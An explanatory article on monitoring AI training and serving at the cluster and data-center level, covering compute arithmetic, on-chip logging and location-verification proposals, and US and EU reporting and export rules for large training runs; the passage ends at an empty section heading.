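# Monitoring AI Training and Serving at the Level of Clusters and Data Centers

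## What is there to monitor, and at which level?

Monitoring AI computing at the level of clusters and data centers means finding out, from outside the chips, how the owners of large collections of AI hardware use that hardware. An auditor may read a company's job records, a meter may log a building's power use, a device on a cable may copy the traffic between machines, or an inspector may count the racks. The main alternative is to monitor from inside the chip, through its circuits or its firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's basic functions. Governments that set rules for the most capable AI systems, alone or by agreement with each other, need some way to check who trains and runs these systems, and both approaches serve that purpose.

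AI systems are hard to track because a model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, but hardware is easier to track. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual reasons: advanced AI requires large amounts of computation, outsiders can detect the space and power the machines use, and the machines can be counted or withheld. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

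### Clusters, training and serving

An accelerator is a chip, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, built for the arithmetic of AI. A server typically holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Racks hold servers, and fast links join many racks into a cluster, whose accelerators can all work on one job. A data center is the building or site that houses one or more clusters.

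Clusters do two main kinds of AI work, training and serving. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in a series of steps. In each step, every accelerator runs its share of the data through the model, then works backward to calculate how the weights should change. The accelerators then combine their results over the network before the next step begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about a second in large runs, with high power use during the calculation and lower power use during the exchange. All the accelerators must wait for the slowest one in every step, so one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run.

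Serving, or inference, means running a finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs. The hardware first processes a user's prompt in a short burst and then generates the answer piece by piece. As Kimpson and colleagues explain, serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the load has no steady rhythm of its own. Serving also doesn't need one giant cluster, because separate copies of the model can answer different users without exchanging data.

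The boundary between training and serving is not sharp. In some of the training that follows the main run, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from them. Generating these attempts resembles serving, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the training machines must wait for finished attempts. Companies also use finished models to write training data for new ones. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the distinction between training and serving as useful but too coarse to verify most of the rules it discusses. Developers also use their clusters for more than the runs that produce named models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points to experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release.

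### A run of 10^26 operations

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies, and some laws set theirs at 10^26 FLOP. A hardware-based estimate of the total is the number of chips times the running time in seconds, the peak FLOP/s of each chip and the utilization, which is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. *Thomson* (2026), a model developer's technical report, uses this formula to place its models below a limit in the EU's AI Act.

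Take 100,000 accelerators with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, at 40% utilization:

- Rate of the cluster: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Time for 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A single chip at the same rate would need almost 8,000 years. That is the basic reason why developers link so many of them.

The inputs are realistic but slightly dated. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format, and *It's All Training* (2026) uses that figure in its accounting. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Those GPUs are newer and faster than the H100.

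Utilization is the uncertain number. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% for small runs on up to 160 GPUs, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 21% in steady operation, or 18% including restarts. At 21%, the example would take 55 days instead of 29. But the Beam team used Nvidia's B300, which has a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and 100,000 of those at 21% would finish the same run in under 25 days. A count of chips and days is therefore of little use unless one also knows the type of chip and how well the software uses it.

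Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the computing equipment, and then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses, which averaged 1.14 in specialized AI data centers in 2023. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, which gives 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips and about 145 MW for the facility at peak. If the facility held that level for 29 days, it would use roughly 100 gigawatt-hours. A later Epoch AI estimate, for Nvidia's GB200 systems, puts total facility power at 2.44 times that of the GPUs, which would give about 170 MW for the same 70 MW of chips. On either estimate, less than half of the electricity that enters the building reaches the accelerators.

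Actual training runs have often lasted longer than a month. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3, which used an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, Epoch AI estimates that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later with improved ones. To use more compute than a run of that length allows, developers have to add chips or combine clusters.

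More chips can also let a job finish sooner, which affects how often inspections are needed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s. If a single job could use all of it at 40% utilization, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, and a monthly inspection could easily miss it.

### From the chip to the country

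The closest place to observe is the chip itself. Accelerators report their own telemetry, such as utilization, temperature and power. An off-chip sensor, which an inspector can own, can also measure power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and found that training was most recognizable by the optimizer update, the moment in each step when the weights change. Measurements from one chip don't show whether it is working alone or as part of a cluster of 100,000.

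At the server level, an observer can compare how heavily several accelerators use their cores and memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests how well the hardware's built-in readings can identify training on a single host.

The cluster is the lowest level at which a large training run appears as one job. The cluster's scheduling records list the machines the operator assigned to that job. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing over a link without interrupting the traffic, can record which machines exchange data, how much they exchange, and how the traffic varies over time.

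At the level of the building, an observer can measure total power and count equipment, but the power reading combines many jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts do this from satellite images, permits and company statements, and they estimate 824 MW of computing equipment for Abilene.

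Above the level of a single building, there are often two companies that know different things. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. A cloud provider knows who rented how many chips and for how long, and can add up one customer's use across several buildings. The AI company knows what the chips computed, and can add up its own use across several providers.

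A country can track chips from factory or port to data center, and its intelligence agencies can look for unreported sites. National monitoring covers the most hardware but reveals the least about how it is used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because one large run could be split across many ordinary sites.

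### Declared and undeclared work

Verification works best when the operator, who runs the hardware, declares what its machines are doing. The verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government, then tests that declaration. In a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into two tasks, each with two parts.

The first task is to check that the declared work matches the operator's description and that it follows the rules. Both checks are needed because an operator can truthfully describe a forbidden training run. The second task is to check that known data centers do no undeclared large-scale work and that there are no hidden data centers or scattered stocks of chips. The paper defines "large-scale" as using thousands of high-end chips over several months. It does not claim to cover smaller uses in general.

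The 100,000-chip cluster shows why a verifier needs both. Over 29 days it provides about 69 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares jobs that total 50 million. The verifier can test those by re-execution, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Even if every sample matched, 19 million chip-hours would remain unexplained. At the example's rate, that is enough for 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The gap does not prove anything, though, because an honest operator could plausibly have one of that size. Epoch AI puts the average power use of large AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

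Baker and colleagues then name six layers of verification, by which they mean six largely independent ways to carry out both tasks:

1. Security features built into the chips, which could keep logs of what the chips do.
2. Network taps on the links between chips or servers.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-execution of declared work.
4. Whistleblower programs for staff.
5. Interviews with staff.
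6. National intelligence activities.

Network taps and analog sensors are the technical layers that don't require modifying the accelerator. Company records are not listed as a separate layer because they are part of the declaration that the verifier has to test. An operator who wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, so Baker and colleagues reason that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it in whichever part of the two tasks the verifier guards least well.

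### Three settings of trust

How much testing the declaration needs depends on who made it. A cooperative company wants to show what it did, so the verifier mainly has to check for mistakes and rough estimates, which can cause large errors. The *Thomson* developer published its full calculation, and its result for the larger model was 2.2 times higher with separate utilization figures for each stage of training than with a uniform 30%.

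A regulated company may cheat if the rule is burdensome enough. It controls its machines, software and logs, but it operates under a government that can demand documents, enter buildings and question the cloud provider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme of this kind, in which developers give notice of large training runs and providers check the notice before they grant access. A suspicious verifier can also ignore the company's utilization figure and assume 100%. The 29-day example then counts as up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26. Under this assumption, a company gains nothing by understating its utilization, but many companies that had stayed below the threshold would also be flagged. A high false-alarm rate (the share of permitted activity that a detector wrongly flags) would make such a rule hard to tolerate.

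A rival state's government may itself be hiding the work. Scher and Thiergart base their analysis on this case, asking how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. The verifier may have reason to distrust the chips, their supply chain and the staff it interviews, and it can enter only where the agreement allows. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that developers could rent capacity in countries outside the arrangement. A verifier might also have to watch smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centers if there are no restrictions, but a state that wanted to break a ban might spread a run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

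## How would the chips themselves report their use?

A verifier who monitors buildings has to find every site used in a distributed training run, whereas a record kept inside each chip would move with the chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for such a record. The plan assumes that an operator would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them.

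Under the plan, firmware on the chips occasionally copies the model weights, the operator keeps training records that can explain each copy, and governments track who owns the chips.

### Snapshots and their explanations

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and place one on each chip. Shavit's procedure uses these shards as evidence:

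1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard to the operator's own storage.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that nobody can turn back into the original data, and in practice no other data would produce the same one.
3. The chip stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
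4. Inspectors later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator has to supply a training record that leads to that shard.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each one. The hash keeps the model secret and stops the operator from presenting a different shard later.

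The training record, which Shavit calls a transcript, contains the settings of the run, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The settings and data almost completely determine what each shard looks like at a given moment. To test a transcript, the verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints and reruns only the training between them. The result should be close to the later checkpoint but not identical, because small hardware differences add up. The rerun happens on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier never sees the data or the weights. The same cluster can also check whether the run followed the rule, for example by testing what the finished model can do.

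This is the least finished part of the plan. It borrows from proof of learning, a method for developers to show that they trained a model they claim as their own. Researchers have found fake records that pass the original test. An operator hiding a forbidden run is also better placed to cheat than someone falsely claiming a model, because the operator knows the true history and might spend more on a fake than the run cost. Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. The chip could log a hash of the settings and data before training starts as a safeguard, but this doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, in which the model can produce its training data during training.

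Shavit suggests that firmware could also take snapshots of a model during serving, in much the same way as during training. But chips also run programs that have no model weights, such as climate simulations, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell these programs from training. Some chips would therefore need to be exempt from logging, at least at first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator had agreed to have monitored, and the exempt chips would be an obvious place for a forbidden run.

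### Why rare snapshots are enough

Each snapshot pauses a chip and can hold up the whole run, so taking fewer snapshots reduces the delay. Shavit's examples use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. Because the timing is random, the chance that a chip makes at least one snapshot in *t* days is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*).

In the 29-day run on 100,000 chips, that rate gives about 10,000 snapshots a day across the cluster. The harder task is to inspect a chip that has one. A snapshot is also evidence of a violation only if the run had already passed the threshold when the chip made it. Suppose that the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the run passes halfway through, and that the operator owns a million chips in total:

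- Chance that a chip in the run made a snapshot in the second half: 1 − e^(−1.45), or about 77%
- Chance that a chip picked at random was in the run and has such a snapshot: 0.1 × 0.77, or about 7.7%
- Inspections needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one: ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.077), or about 29

So an inspector would need to examine about 30 chips out of a million. The sample size depends on the share of the operator's chips that took part in the run. If the run had used 1% of them instead of 10%, the inspector would need to examine about 300.

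An operator might try to hide a run by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that this improves the chance of avoiding detection by less than 5%, because a longer run gives inspectors more rounds to find one of the chips.

The method takes far fewer inspections to catch large runs than small ones. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP with 90% probability would take 60 inspections a year for an operator with 100,000 H100s, and that catching a run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take more than 24,000 for the same operator.

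Shavit also estimates how many inspections it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of 10^25 FLOP. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The rate of 1,000 chips a year is an assumption, though, and the workload would grow with the world's stock of chips unless the threshold rose too.

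All of these numbers depend on a complete list of the operator's chips. Shavit therefore wants an international group of governments to register each chip at the factory and track it to its owner, which would also help them search for hidden sites. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the kind that efficient training needs.

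### A second processor to watch the first

Shavit's logging depends on the accelerator's own firmware. In *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose using a separate device instead, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It consists of a "guarantee processor", which monitors the accelerator's activity and checks it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure around both the processor and the accelerator.

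In the stronger version of the design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so the verifier doesn't have to trust what happens inside the accelerator. The processor could replace the part that connects the accelerator to the network. Processors on different accelerators can also exchange signed messages, and Petrie and Aarne work through an example in which the processors count the total FLOP of a run that uses many accelerators. The rules can be updated, but only with the approval of parties named in advance, which could include several governments.

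A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of any attempt to open it. This is enough for checking past use, because an operator who wants to appear compliant can't risk opening many of them. Enforcing a promise about future use requires stronger protection, because a state might decide to break the agreement openly. The enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker could get around the rules.

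How long this would take depends on how manufacturers add the device. Building it into new accelerators offers the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1–4 years to change the leading designs and that the new chips would need another 2.7–3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years. They want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current wave of data center construction. But even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, its new chips would not displace the older ones before the end of 2028.

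Fitting the device to existing accelerators would be faster. It could go into a spare expansion slot or replace a network or management component. But an attacker could more easily separate an added part from the accelerator or feed it false readings. Changing only the firmware would be faster still, but the system would be no more secure than the chips already are.

### Checking where a chip is

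A location check tests whether a chip is still where its owner says it is, but doesn't show what the chip is computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that the verifier's server sends the chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow network or a deliberate delay can make a chip seem farther away, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as its secret key stays inside it.

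The United States is close to passing a law on this subject, though the law aims to stop smuggling to China rather than to monitor training. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December 2026 the bill received the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by Bloomberg's Eastland. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

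The Chip Security Act might not lead to location checks on chips. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", although a release from the act's supporters, summarized in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, describes location verification as a requirement. Eastland describes the version in the defense bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department could therefore accept manual counts of chips instead. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, fairly objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit. Shavit's snapshots are taken at random times for the same reason.

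The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not comment. Weeks later, as Eastland reported, the company announced a new condition for specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States. They would have to run Nvidia software called Fleet Intelligence, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking cooperative customers' chips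 is infeasible, but smugglers would try to avoid running the software.

### What the designs have to trust

All of these designs rely on code that the operator can't alter. Many chips can already reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, and some also block a return to an older version. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. But Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections. The plan relies on inspectors finding the physical damage afterward.

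The designs also rely on each chip having a secret key, which it uses to prove its identity and sign its records. If an attacker extracts the key, another device can send false logs or location replies that appear to come from that chip. Nvidia's H100 already has a built-in key and supports confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator and lets an outsider check what code is running. But Harack and colleagues warn that Nvidia did not design this feature to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

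Older chips are another gap. Shavit noted in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. These chips might be impossible to upgrade or even find, which limits how small a run the system can reliably detect.

Trust in the chip's maker is the problem with no clear solution. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to examine every transistor without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Chinese engineers could take apart a dozen Nvidia chips and still not know whether the next one had a hidden function, and American engineers would have the same problem with Huawei's. The two sides could watch each other's chip design and production, but this would expose some of the companies' most valuable secrets.

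One reply from supporters of on-chip monitoring is that a large run needs thousands of chips, so an operator would have to tamper with many of them, and random inspections would probably find at least one. Harack and colleagues agree that random inspection can limit this kind of cheating. It doesn't help if an operator needs only one altered device, for example to steal data from an entire rack.

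Another reply is to publish the design of the security components. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to integrate an open design called Caliptra, which gives a chip a protected starting point for checking its own code. A rival government can look for backdoors in a published design, but publication can't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne propose moving the checking to a dedicated "guarantee processor" that is easier to audit than the accelerator. This is probably the best reply, but the guarantee processor would still have to handle the accelerator's data without slowing it down much.

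The main advantage of on-chip monitoring is that the log stays with the chip, even if the owner sells the chip, moves it to a secret building or uses it in a run split across several data centers. A meter or network recorder covers only the place where it is installed. The verifier still has to get hold of the chip or receive its signed messages. If an operator can't produce a chip that an inspector has selected, or the chip stops sending messages, that may be a reason to investigate. But AI chips fail often, so missing messages alone are weak evidence.

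### On the chip or beside it?

Harack and colleagues, in a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compare mechanisms inside the accelerator with mechanisms elsewhere. They see good reasons to use the chip itself, since it does the computation that matters, comes from a concentrated supply chain, and is complex enough to be hard for less capable attackers to modify. An on-chip mechanism can also enforce a rule directly, for example by limiting the chip's speed until it receives a license.

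The objections to new on-chip features are about time and trust. The features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and might require companies such as Nvidia and Huawei to take part. Off-chip devices, such as recorders on network links, might need as little as several months of focused work. They can often use older manufacturing methods, which produce simpler chips that both sides can inspect or make together, and they work with accelerators that have no monitoring features.

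The comparison favors off-chip devices for an agreement that has to start soon, but the estimate of several months assumes a concentrated effort that nobody has yet made. Harack and colleagues say that the cost and difficulty of verifying network traffic at scale are uncertain. One of their two main proposals still relies on the chip, using the confidential computing that leading chips already offer, and the other uses new network hardware. They suggest that states could run both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems with different keys. They mostly set aside Shavit's scheme, which they credit as the main inspiration for much of their report, because its snapshot feature does not yet exist.

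### How large an enclosure?

Off-chip devices can be trusted only if nobody can bypass them, so the verifier has to seal and guard some physical space. For the 100,000-chip cluster, this could mean sealing and guarding 100,000 individual enclosures, about 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, or one building.

An enclosure around each chip, as in the flexHEG design, gives the closest view of how the chip is used and can stay with it when it moves to a new site. But a large model needs many chips at once, so the enclosures have to exchange information before anyone can check a rule about the whole run.

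Harack and colleagues think a larger unit, the pod, is better suited to many rules. A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, such as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. A gateway machine could record what enters and leaves the pod without recording the far heavier traffic between the chips inside. The main inconvenience is repairs, because chips often need replacing and an inspector might have to be present each time someone opened the pod.

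A whole building has the fewest entrances to guard. Inspectors could examine all the equipment once, then rely on cameras, sensors and occasional return visits. But a large building gives an operator more room to hide a small transmitter, and the operator could disguise secret data as noise in ordinary outgoing traffic. Harack and colleagues suggest recording traffic at both the pods and the building, so a cheater would have to get past two sets of devices.

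Owners of military chips may refuse to reveal where the chips are. For these chips, Harack and colleagues suggest a data center in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal the container, and the owner could then move it to a secret location while its sensors kept reporting. But the sensors could give the location away. If the verifier set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, the exact time the sensors registered it would show how far away the container was. Shielding and less precise sensors might reduce this risk, but the proposal is highly speculative.

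## What can cloud providers and AI companies report about their clusters?

Guarantee processors and sealed pods would take time to build, but companies already keep records about their chips. They need job logs to run clusters, contracts and bills to rent them out, and shipping papers to export chips. A government can order companies to hand over some of this information, as the United States did in 2023.

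### The US order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups (Section 4.2; Federal Register, 2023). Developers of the most powerful general models had to report their current and planned training, how they protected their model weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large cluster had to report its location and computing power.

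The Commerce Department was to define the technical conditions. Until it did, these applied:

- **Models:** more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training, or more than 10^23 if the training used mainly biological sequence data.
- **Clusters:** machines in a single data center, with connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

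The cluster test used peak speed, so an owner could work out the answer from the number and type of chips, regardless of what the machines were doing. The 100,000 accelerators in the running example, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, come to exactly 10^20 FLOP/s. At full speed they would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. In effect, the order covered clusters that could in theory complete a reportable training run in under two weeks.

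The conditions on location and link speed narrowed the test. Two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links joined them, even without a direct cable. The speed condition excluded halls of loosely connected servers, which would be bad at training one large model. Because of the location condition, an owner with 90,000 of the example's chips in each of two data centers would not have had to report either cluster, even if one job used both, though the developer would still have had to report the model.

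The order also didn't specify a number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit format used for the earlier figures, so the threshold could be about 100,000 H100s using the 16-bit format or about 50,000 using the 8-bit one.

For cloud providers, the order only told the Commerce Department to propose rules. Under these rules, a US provider would have had to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of this size. The provider's foreign resellers would have had to verify each customer's identity and record the customer's name, address, contact details, payment method, login times, and IP addresses.

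President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A second order, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

### Which duties apply at the end of 2026

No federal requirement appears to have replaced the one to report large training runs and clusters inside the United States. The closest is an export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on November 19, 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows its advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate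 parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers that share workloads count as one.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the 2023 cluster threshold. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. So the rule in effect limits how much computing power a data center can rent to these companies without a license, whatever they use it for.

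The rule requires suppliers to keep evidence that a foreign data center checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The check also has to reach beyond the direct customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule covers a customer who rents chips to train or supply models for one of the restricted companies. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

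Some suppliers also have to file monthly reports. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license, but if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the supplier can instead report the parties, destination, product and quantity each month. These reports would help BIS keep a register of chips, but they contain no information about how the chips are used.

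ChinaTalk points out that the rule doesn't currently cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also cites Megaspeed, an intermediary that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under US criminal investigation. The case suggests how chips can reach Chinese users through companies that seem unconnected to them.

The rule also exempts data centers that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. Customer records can show that a video company rents the chips, but not whether it uses them to rank videos or to train a language model. The exemption could matter a great deal, because the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a single company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

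It is also unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to say that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it that authority but has not become law.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The law uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, but it doesn't require them to publish compute accounts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests these frameworks as a first place to publish such accounts.

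The European Union imposes a more direct duty to report training compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Annex XI also requires companies to document the computation, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

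The timing matters because large clusters are fast. The 100,000-chip cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, and a notice two weeks later would arrive more than halfway through the 29-day run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, proposes notification when a company commits the resources for the main training run, before the run starts.

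### What goes into the number

The Commission lets companies estimate training compute from the hardware, with the formula from the 29-day example, or from the model. For many large language models, the second method is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For example, the Commission calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

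Deciding what to count is harder. If a company generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, experiments that taught its researchers something but did not contribute to the model, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs help train a smaller one. A company could therefore use most of its compute to train a parent and release a smaller model with a total below the threshold. The parent would need its own count if the company also put it on the market. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in this kind of accounting create loopholes.

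The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the company's own best judgment. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have met the standard even if it used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Even this margin is hard for some developers to meet. The two estimates for the larger *Thomson* model differed by a factor of 2.2, so they could not both be within it.

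The EU's compute figure covers a single model, while reporting under the 2023 US order would have covered clusters too. A regulator who knows that training a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP can't tell from that how many chips the company has or what its other chips were doing. The Commission can request information, evaluate models, demand changes and impose fines, but its listed powers don't include inspecting data centers.

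### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would verify their customers, keep records that regulators can use, protect the systems they host, and act against customers who break the rules. The researchers argue that providers already have most of the information they need to estimate how much computation a customer uses and whether that customer is training or serving a large model.

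Consider a customer who rents the 100,000-chip cluster for 29 days. Without reading any of the customer's data, the provider knows:

- the number and type of the chips, and which building they are in
- when the rental began and ended
- how much data moved between the machines and in and out of the cluster
- what the customer paid, and who paid the bill

This sets an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the number the chips could perform at 100% utilization. The provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer performed 10^26 operations, performed 10^25, or left the chips idle. Network use can narrow the range, because training a large model usually requires heavy traffic among all the machines.

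Rental bills are useful evidence of how many chip-hours a customer used, because the customer doesn't want to pay for more than it used and the provider doesn't want to charge for less. To falsify the total, both companies would have to change their books and keep the payments consistent. They might still agree to do this, since a provider that reports its largest customer to a regulator may lose that customer. The legal penalty for false reporting has to outweigh that loss.

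Some providers know much less. A customer who rents whole machines can control all the software on them, so the provider may have little information from inside the machines. Other data center companies supply only space, power and cooling for machines that a tenant owns. An advisory on Mondaq (2026) notes that these companies may have assumed that US export controls weren't their concern, and recommends that they find out which GPUs they house, who owns and uses them, and for what purposes. A customer can also divide a job among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

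A regulator can't compare independent reports from the developer and the provider when they are the same company. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs in its own data centers. It may charge its research teams internally for computing time, but the same management controls both sets of billing records, so neither is an independent check on the other. The regulator has to rely on what the company reports about its machines until someone checks it.

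### Accounts for a whole company

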